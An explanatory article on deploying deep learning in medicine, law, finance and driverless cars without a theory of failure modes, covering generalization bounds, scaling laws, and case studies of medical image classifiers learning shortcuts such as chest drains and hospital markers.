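# Deep learning in medicine, law, finance and driverless cars without a complete theory of how it fails

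## How these networks are built, and what a theory of their failures would supply

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. A developer collects many cases with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program called a deep neural network until its outputs match those answers. The method is now used in work where mistakes can injure people or make them lose money or a lawsuit. No existing theory lets a developer list in advance the inputs on which a given network will go wrong. The people who release these systems therefore rely on other forms of assurance, meaning work that justifies confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

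In diagnosis, networks mark suspected disease on medical images such as scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized over 1,600 AI-based devices by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In a study reported in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), about three quarters of the 1,430 records up to the end of 2025 fell under radiology. Those records begin in 1995, so some cover older techniques, and an authorization does not show that any clinic uses the device.

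Lawyers use language models to search for cases, summarize documents and write drafts. These models are networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The Daily Record's *How are MD attorneys using AI in practices?* (2026) reports a survey by 8am, a business platform for lawyers, in which 69% of US legal professionals said they use general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Banks and lenders use networks to estimate whether a borrower will repay and to flag payments that look fraudulent, and trading firms use them to forecast prices. Financial firms keep most of these models private, so it is hard to say how widely they are used. In driverless cars, networks identify vehicles, people and signs in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and predict where each will move. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its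 cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

### Training and testing

A network built to detect stop signs in road photographs, for example, receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values, x, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function before passing its output to the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The network's final output is a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the photograph contains a stop sign. This output is written f(x; w), where w stands for all the weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

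Training needs a set of n photographs, each with the right answer y attached, and a loss function, which is a formula for how far an output lies from the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the photograph does show a stop sign, an output of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The computer looks for weights that make the average loss small:

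L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Calculus supplies the gradient, ∇L(w), which gives for every weight the change in average loss that would follow from a slight increase in that weight. The computer then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η sets the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

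Developers choose the data, the loss, the arrangement of layers and the step size, but nobody chooses what any single weight does. Much of the method's power comes from letting networks learn which features of an image to use, which engineers previously had to work out by hand. With deep learning, the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, fell from 26% to less than 3%, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Leaving the weights to training also makes networks opaque. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a network often holds millions or even billions of individually adjusted weights, and that its developers can only hope that a system which works on the training examples will work on all similar ones.

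To check that hope, developers hold back part of the data from training and use it as a test set. Suppose the network gets 300 of 10,000 test photographs wrong. Its estimated error rate is 3%, and by ordinary statistics the true rate is between roughly 2.7% and 3.3%, provided that future photographs come from the same source as the test photographs. A network's generalization is how well it performs on data outside its training set. Mathematicians have also derived generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on fresh data than on its training data. The standard bounds also assume that the fresh data come from the same source as the training data.

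A network's performance can drop after even a small change in conditions. The National Academies describe racing drones steered by a network that had learned by trial and error. The drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed them once the organizers changed the track slightly.

### The data as specification

Conventional software has a written specification of what each component must do, and a tester can check the program against it. According to the National Academies, the specification for a component that learns is the set of training examples. There is often no alternative. For example, nobody knows how to write down, in terms of pixel values, what it means for an image to contain a car.

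A specification made of examples is always incomplete. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The examples give the right answer for only a few of these images. Elsewhere, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. Networks sometimes violate this assumption. Researchers can change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite small stickers that make a classifier misread real traffic signs.

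The training examples may also teach a network something that nobody intended. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs found that it treated snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Presumably most of the bears in the training photographs stood in snow, in which case the loss function would not reward recognising the animal over recognising the snow. The system is therefore liable to classify a dog on snow as a bear. This is an example of a failure mode, a specific, repeatable way in which a system goes wrong under conditions that someone can describe.

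Engineers deal with the lack of a complete theory of failure partly by restricting a system to stated conditions, such as certain places, speeds, weather or types of patient. These conditions are its operational design domain. A car's domain might be freeways in daylight and good weather. Keeping the car within its domain is itself a technical problem. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a freeway, but checking for fog requires a camera and usually another network, which makes its own errors.

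Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may cover part of the domain poorly, as when most images of stop signs were taken on clear days and the car then drives through snow. Developers may have simulated the data because real examples of dangerous situations are scarce, and the simulator differs from the road. The mix of cases may also change. Training lowers the average error by allowing more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate climbs when those cases become common. Medical imaging systems often have this problem when developers train them on data from a university hospital and sell them to a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

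### What engineers of bridges and aircraft know before release

The central tenet of classical safety engineering, in Bloomfield and Rushby's account, is "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure that the engineers did this correctly. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Meeting this standard requires much more than a low error rate on a test set.

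For a bridge, the hazards include collapse under load and cracking from fatigue. Engineers know the causes and the limits, such as the stress at which a given steel starts to deform permanently. The safety margin is the gap between the limit and the worst load they expect. Suppose a beam fails at 300 tonnes and the heaviest expected traffic puts 150 tonnes on it. Engineers can tell that the beam will hold a new type of vehicle that puts 160 tonnes on it, because the theory of structures covers every static load below the limit, not only the loads that somebody has tried. Testing a neural network measures its average performance on cases like those in the test set, but no comparable theory shows whether it will handle the next photograph correctly.

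A flight-control system is also software, which makes it a closer comparison with a network. Engineers list hazards and go through the components one at a time, asking how each could fail and what would follow (failure mode and effects analysis). From this they derive requirements, then specifications, then code. They must show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the code meets the specifications, and that any code not needed to meet a requirement does no unacceptable harm. Throughout, they separate the critical parts from the rest so that a fault in one place cannot spread.

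The target for all this work comes from aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at no more than about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, based on 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each.

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas a safety-critical system calls for an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The first figure is a share of inputs and the second is a rate per hour, so they can't be compared directly. A camera network that classifies ten frames a second and gets 3% of them wrong makes over a thousand errors an hour, though most of them may do no harm because the next frame corrects them.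 The gap is still enormous, and it reflects a difference in the kind of claim each field makes. Machine-learning researchers mostly make average-case claims, about performance over typical inputs, while safety engineers want worst-case claims, which hold for every input in a stated set.

Classical methods also have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and they regard the assumptions about a system's environment as often the most fault-prone part of the work. People have also used technologies before understanding them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis laid the ground for thermodynamics, and doctors have long prescribed medicines whose mechanism nobody knew. Sensible use is possible without a theory, but it has to rely more on other evidence.

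### What a complete theory would contain

Let F(w) be the set of inputs, within the operational design domain, on which a network with weights w gives an unacceptable output. A complete theory of the network's failure modes would let an engineer work out four things about F(w) before release.

- Which inputs belong to it, in terms that someone can check beforehand, such as "stop signs with more than a third of the face under snow".
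- How often such inputs turn up in use, which is the probability of F(w) under the conditions of deployment.
- How badly each failure turns out. Mistaking a lorry for a van seldom matters, and mistaking it for open sky may kill someone.
- What a repair changes elsewhere. If retraining replaces w by w′, the engineer needs to know which inputs belong to F(w′) that did not belong to F(w).

In a well-partitioned flight-control system, an engineer can correct one module and show that the others behave as before. In a neural network, the same weights help produce the answers to very different inputs. Further training on snow-covered stop signs can change any of those weights, so the network may make mistakes on inputs it used to handle correctly. Developers can rerun the test set to look for new errors, but this won't reveal errors on inputs outside it.

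A complete theory of this kind is probably unattainable. To identify exactly which inputs belong to F(w), it would need an independent criterion for the right answer, and people use networks largely where they cannot write one down. The frequency of failure also depends on roads, patients and markets as much as on the weights, so no study of the network alone could determine it. A more realistic hope is for roughly what bridge engineers have, which is a list of the conditions under which failures occur, with a frequency and severity for each and an estimate of how reliable the list is.

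### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People who call a deep network unpredictable may be referring to any of three gaps, and closing one does not necessarily close the others.

An *unknown rate* means that nobody knows how often the system fails in actual use. The test set gives a failure rate for data like the test data, but distribution shift can make that rate worthless without any visible sign. The solution is to measure the rate again on data from the place of use. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred cases, but very badly for those that happen once in a billion.

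An *unknown kind* of failure is one that nobody has listed. The National Academies use the term "open world" for settings in which new things keep turning up even inside the operational design domain: a new sort of vehicle, or a new disease. Measuring the overall error rate helps little, because the measurement cannot include what has not yet appeared. Developers can add a novelty detector, which compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of familiar inputs and raises an alarm when they differ. But training produces only the features that the training task requires. If height is enough to separate lorries from cars in the training data, the network may represent nothing about how a vehicle moves, and a vehicle that is new only in how it moves would then look familiar to the detector. Developers can try the detector on novelties they have collected, but the National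 Academies acknowledge that nobody can test before release whether these resemble the novelties still to come.

An *unknown instance* is a milder problem. Here the developer knows the kinds of failure and their rates but not whether this particular scan or frame is one of the failures. Older branches of engineering routinely handle this problem. A manufacturer may know that one bolt in 10,000 has a flaw without knowing which, so the designer makes the joint strong enough to hold if any one bolt fails. For networks, the corresponding tool is calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a car's software assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading, the pedestrian should end up in one of them 99 times in 100. A car with calibrated confidence can slow down and gather more data when that confidence is low. But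 calibration is also an average, and it holds only for data like those the developers used to set it. After a distribution shift, a stated 0.99 may correspond to 0.9 or 0.6, and the developer no longer knows the failure rate either.

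## What current theory predicts, and what it leaves out

Most existing theory is about averages. Statistical learning theory, the oldest branch, gives an upper limit on how often a trained network will be wrong on new cases. More recent research predicts how average performance improves as developers add data and computing power. Neither identifies which cases a network will get wrong.

### The classical bound

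Suppose someone finishes training a network, then counts its mistakes on n new labelled examples drawn independently from one source. Its true error is the share of examples it would get wrong over endless further draws from that source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the observed error rate is more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²).

Training breaks the condition that the network comes first, because the computer picks the weights that do best on those very examples. Among many candidate networks, a few will do well by luck. With K candidates, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by more than ε is at most K·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all K networks at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

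true error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square-root term is the margin. It shrinks as the number of examples grows and increases with ln K, which measures the capacity of the set of networks, or how many different patterns the set can fit. For infinite sets, theorists replace ln K with other measures of capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a guarantee of this kind exists if and only if the capacity is finite, and that a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

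For large networks, the margin is too wide to be useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. If each weight takes 32 bits of memory, there are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks, so ln K is about 36.6 million. Dividing by 2n, or 100,000, and taking the square root gives a margin of about 19. The classifier made no mistakes on the training photographs and labelled 89% of the test photographs correctly, but the bound on its true error is 1,900%. Theorists call a bound above 100% vacuous because it holds for any network. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points would take about 1.8 billion training photographs.

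Zhang and colleagues also showed that more careful arithmetic would not fix this approach. They gave every training photograph a random label and retrained the same network with the same settings. It reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78% on the test photographs, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, it had also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% on the test. (This is lower than the earlier 89% because the comparison leaves out regularization, the usual methods for discouraging a network from memorizing its examples.) On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

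A bound calculated only from the training error, the number of examples and the set of possible networks is the same for both CIFAR-10 runs. It must be at least about 90% to hold for the network trained on random labels, which makes it useless for the other network, whose test error is 14%. Explaining why the second network works therefore requires something else, such as the patterns in the data or the particular weights that training finds.

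Many researchers now say that training tends to find simple networks among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation gets its credibility from classical theory, whose theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of networks. The newer explanation concerns the simplicity of a single network, which can mean, for instance, that its weights are small. Sterkenburg and colleagues think no theorem connects such a property to low error on new data.

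### Compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") improve on the classical calculation by treating networks unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total probability of one over all possible networks. A network that receives a large share gets a small margin. In the compression version, the analyst fixes a code for describing networks, and a network whose description is b bits long receives a share of 2^(−b). The margin then depends on b, as in the formula that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use as their starting point, written here for error rates:

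true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A code that spends 32 bits on every weight reproduces the classical result. The bound is tighter when training finds a network with a much shorter description. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a margin of ten points would require a description of about 1,400 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per weight. The theorem applies to a single network and holds for any code the analyst fixes in advance, even a perverse one. It can certify a network that turns out to have a short description, but it doesn't explain why training found that network.

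Researchers have brought these bounds below 100% for steadily larger networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the work from a 2017 result by Dziugaite and Roy to large language models. It includes a bound of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is informative, but it is too weak to justify releasing a medical device. The methods usually compress the network or add randomness to its weights, so the bound covers the altered network, which may not be the one in use.

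Qiu and colleagues produced the newest results for language models by finding a shorter way to describe a network. They train two models side by side. The "teacher" learns from real text, while the "student" generates candidate passages and trains on those that a rule based on the teacher accepts. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random-number generator can regenerate all the candidates, so the description only has to record which were accepted. That takes few bits when the two models already make similar predictions. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of one), the description takes roughly one bit per weight. The resulting bounds for models with billions of weights are the tightest so far, and they get tighter as models grow.

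These bounds are still fairly loose. For language models, Qiu and colleagues bound the average loss per token with a related formula. With one bit per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a margin of at least 0.64. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model could give the right token, on average, little more than half the probability it gave in training and still satisfy the bound. The guarantee also covers only the student, not the teacher, and only the average over all tokens. Few tokens in a legal brief belong to case citations, so a model could have an excellent average loss and still invent cases.

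Bounds work better when the data determine only a small part of the system. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to models that developers train further after initial training, where the description needs to cover only the change in the weights. A legal software company might leave a language model's weights alone and use 10,000 labelled examples only to choose a prompt, the instruction placed before each question. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits to describe, which gives a margin of about ten points. At 2,000 tokens, the margin exceeds 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this problem by assigning higher initial probability to prompts that seem promising, which shortens their descriptions.

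### What a test set guarantees

A developer who keeps 10,000 cases out of training can avoid these difficulties. The network is now fixed before it meets the test cases, so K is 1 and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. To cover errors in both directions with 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(2/0.05) / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The number of weights does not enter into it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, which got 10.95% of its test photographs wrong, the true error lies between about 9.6% and 12.3%. (The narrower interval given earlier for 300 mistakes in 10,000 is an approximation that takes advantage of the low error rate. Hoeffding's margin holds at any error rate.)

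The guarantee weakens if developers use the test set to choose a network. Suppose they prepare 1,000 versions, test them all on the same 10,000 cases and release the best. The margin that covers all 1,000 is about 2.3 points. If they instead keep redesigning the network in response to its test results, this calculation no longer applies, because the later versions depend on the test data.

More seriously, the guarantee does not hold after a distribution shift. Suppose a network for reading scans has a measured error of 3%, which bounds its true error at 4.4%. The hospital then buys a new scanner that produces a tenth of its images. If the test set contained no images from that scanner, the network could get every image from it wrong without contradicting the bound, and the overall error could reach 14%. Compression bounds have the same weakness. Even without a shift, a network that meets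 the 4.4% bound could fail on every patient with some condition, provided those patients make up no more than 4.4% of the total.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar distinction between verification methods that give formal guarantees and statistical methods that give only probabilistic ones. At 95% confidence, up to one test set in 20 may give a confidence interval that misses the true value, and the developer can't tell from the result whether theirs is one of them.

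The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is basing its planned AI rules on a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the concept paper calls for quantifiable generalization bounds, verification against a formal specification, and stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions. The capacity bound could not meet the first requirement for a network with millions of weights, as the arithmetic above shows. A held-out test could produce a usable number, but Christensen and colleagues add that statistical testing alone would not satisfy the agency's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness over a very large input space.

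### Scaling laws and "learning mechanics"

Since about 2017, researchers have also been finding regularities by experiment. The best known are scaling laws. Within one family of network designs, the loss on test data falls along a predictable curve as developers increase the amount of data, the number of weights or the computing power. The curve is a power law. For data, it has the form

test loss ≈ a · n^(−α)

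where a and α are constants that researchers measure by training smaller models. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the loss by about 21%. Developers can therefore forecast the average performance of an expensive model before they build it. They still have to measure α, since no theory reliably predicts it for realistic networks.

Forecasting a network's average loss is not enough to predict how it will perform on a particular kind of input. The average loss can fall while errors on some rare cases become more common. Two networks with the same test loss may also behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification that is well documented in medical imaging.

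In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see scaling laws as part of an emerging science they call learning mechanics, and they present five lines of evidence for it.

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. If the non-linear functions are removed from a deep network, for instance, researchers can calculate the order in which it learns. It picks up the strongest correlations between inputs and answers first.
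- Networks become easier to analyse as they grow towards infinite size. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, a very wide network either learns new internal features or barely changes the ones it started with.
- Some overall quantities follow simple laws. Besides the scaling laws, there is a pattern in how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. When the computer uses the whole training set at every step, this sharpness typically rises until it levels off near 2/η, where η is the step size.
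- Theory can separate the effects of some training settings. With the right scaling of weights and step sizes, developers can tune a small network and reuse its settings for a much larger one.
- Different networks often arrive at similar results. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

These results differ in strength. The method for transferring settings already saves developers money, while Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent similarity between networks depends heavily on how researchers measure it. All five lines of research favor accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Simon and colleagues compare this approach to the physics of gases, which relates pressure to volume and temperature without following each molecule. They think following individual weights in a practical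 network is "all but hopeless", and they do not want a theory that describes everything, which they liken to a map as large as the world.

Even if finished, such a theory would not predict individual failures. Of the four things a complete theory of failure would supply, it comes closest to predicting how often errors occur, provided someone can describe the data the network receives in use. It might also help predict what further training will change. How much harm an error causes depends on what the car or the doctor does next, which is outside the network.

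A theory of deep learning might identify some kinds of failure in advance. Networks simple enough to solve mathematically learn weak correlations last, and experiments suggest that real networks often learn simpler functions first. If real networks do behave like the solvable ones, a theory could predict that a network trained on photographs of bears in snow will learn to recognize the snow before the shape of the animal. It could also predict which rare patterns a network is unlikely to have learned by the end of training. To make such predictions, researchers would need to know which statistics of real photographs or documents affect what a network learns, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

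Proponents of a theory of deep learning say it would improve safety, but the benefit would be indirect. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI systems, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. A theory that identified the important variables could help with reliability, oversight and control. It could also give a firmer mathematical basis to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. These are reasons to pursue the research, but they give a hospital or a carmaker little help in judging a particular network today.

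### Whether a theory is possible

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large trained network. He means a theory like those engineers have for other devices, simple enough to reason with and able to predict the output for any input. He thinks testing is valuable because it builds confidence in such a theory, which then covers the cases nobody tested.

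Worden's main illustration is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests. An ordinary calculator that passed the same tests would deserve trust, because we understand the procedure it follows and can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. The table has no procedure to understand, so Worden concludes that we know only that the program works in those 120 cases. He thinks a neural network is in the same position. A theory of it would be a list of billions of weights, and we could get a prediction from the list only by running the network. Further training can't help, because it makes the list harder to explain.

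Simon and colleagues do not discuss Worden, but they answer several similar objections. They argue that networks are not opaque in principle, because researchers can record every weight and every step of training. They see complexity as the obstacle, and physicists have often found simple laws for the overall behaviour of complex systems. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that the large networks worth studying are recent and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. They accept that a full account of language models is far off, but point to partial theories that developers already use, such as those for choosing step sizes.

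These replies only partly answer Worden's argument, because the two sides want different things from a theory. Simon and colleagues would count a law for the average loss as a success, but it would fail Worden's test because it does not predict the output for a given input.

Worden nevertheless overstates what follows from the lack of an input-output theory. Even without a theory of the table, a tester who draws the 120 pairs of numbers at random and finds that the table gets them all right can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 2.5% of pairs drawn in the same way. Worden himself allows that a self-driving taxi may be safe if its expected safety is better than a human driver's and nobody can sabotage it, and testers establish expected safety by collecting statistics. He is right that the sample cannot show whether the table will multiply one particular pair correctly.

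A theory would not have to list every weight. Qiu and colleagues needed about one bit per weight to describe a language model, and they found that larger models can have shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss. But one bit per weight is still 125 megabytes for a model with a billion weights, and recovering the model from its description means repeating the student model's training, so no engineer could reason from such a description. For small networks, researchers have proved general properties. Christensen and colleagues cite a proof of ten such properties for early networks meant to keep aircraft from colliding, though the computation the method requires grows exponentially with the size of the network.

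Worden's argument is most convincing about inputs that look almost the same as ones a network has handled correctly but that produce dangerous outputs. He expects people to keep finding such inputs, and the altered images that fool classifiers are already examples. Neither a bound on the average error nor a scaling law rules them out. He proposes enclosing the network in a separate component that engineers can analyse and that can block any of the network's outputs.

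## How medical image classifiers learn the wrong cue

Researchers have no theory that predicts a medical imaging network's individual errors, but by examining trained networks they have repeatedly traced errors to shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, patient position in X-rays used to detect COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays used to detect collapsed lungs.

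### How a shortcut forms

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the only sign may be a faint line at the edge of the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, then take more X-rays to see whether the lung is re-expanding. A hospital's archive therefore contains many images labeled "pneumothorax" in which a drain is easy to see.

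Suppose developers take 100 images with pneumothorax and 100 without from such an archive. A drain appears in 80 of the pneumothorax images and 5 of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the classifier have only two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the image shows a drain, and x₂ is 1 if it shows something like the edge of a collapsed lung. Because that line is faint, x₂ is 1 in only 55 of the pneumothorax images and, by mistake, in 30 of the others. The classifier's estimated probability of pneumothorax is

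p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

where w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. With the logarithmic loss, one step of gradient descent changes w₁ by η times the average of (y − p)x₁, where y is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. If all the weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every image. The first step then adds η × 0.5 × (80 − 5)/200, or about 0.19η, to w₁, but only η × 0.5 × (55 − 30)/200, or about 0.06η, to w₂. The weight on the drain grows three times as fast. After many steps, the classifier assigns a high probability to pneumothorax images with drains, so y − p is close to zero for them and they have little further effect. Most of the remaining pressure to use the lung edge comes from the 20 pneumothorax images without a drain.

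A test set from the same archive will not reveal the problem, because about 80% of its pneumothorax images also contain drains. Medical studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier that relied only on drains would rank 76% of these image pairs correctly and tie on 23%, for an AUC of 0.875. In an emergency department where patients arrive untreated, no image shows a drain, so every pair would be a tie and the AUC would drop to 0.5.

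### Subgroups hidden inside a label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a real network. The network reproduced a well-known published classifier and was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

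Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" or "fracture" covers several unrecorded subgroups, and a classifier can score well overall but do poorly on one of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. A network for detecting hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994, caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set but only 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were in that group. It also caught only 90% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist had described as subtle. It probably did worse on these subgroups because some fractures are rare and others are hard to see.

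Poor labels can have a similar effect. In one collection of limb X-rays, the original labels were only "normal" or "abnormal", and just 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.98 for metal hardware such as surgical screws.

Developers can look for hidden subgroups in several ways. Experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test set for them, but they will miss any they do not think of. An auditor can study the network's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can also cluster images by the network's internal representation of them and compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those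 in the low-error cluster. They found almost nothing useful when they applied the same method to the limb X-rays.

### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

A shortcut can also come from the way developers assemble their data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had pneumonia labels, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

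The network trained on both hospitals looked by far the best, with an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined test was easier because a network could raise its score by recognizing which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues' published figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the rest came from the NIH. Averaging those two shares gives an expected AUC of 0.86 for ranking the images purely by hospital, and the researchers got 0.861 when they tested this.

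Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Differences in scanners or image compression may explain this.

To test whether the difference in disease rates had inflated the scores, they then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

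| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both, with natural pneumonia rates | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, with 5% pneumonia at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Both, with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

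Among the artificial sets shown here, the network that scored highest on its own hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. A developer who chose between the networks using an ordinary test set would have picked the worst one for a new hospital. But the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the score of 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the score of 0.732.

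A network trained for use in a single hospital can still learn the wrong cue. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues realized only after inspecting the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colors.

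### COVID-19 X-rays

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, and many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation. Their positive images were 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their negative images were the NIH collection.

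DeGrave and colleagues report that the resulting networks had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from these sources, but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, since the positive and negative ones came from the same region. Those networks did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the original collection.

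The same drop appeared in simpler networks and in networks trained and tested with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The result with stricter labels makes it less likely that the drop occurred only because some infected patients at the Spanish hospitals had normal-looking lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Maps of which pixels most affected the output often highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. When they swapped random patches of the same size, only about four in 1,000 had a larger effect. The positive image still received a probability of nearly 99% with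 the other marker, so the marker was not the only cue.

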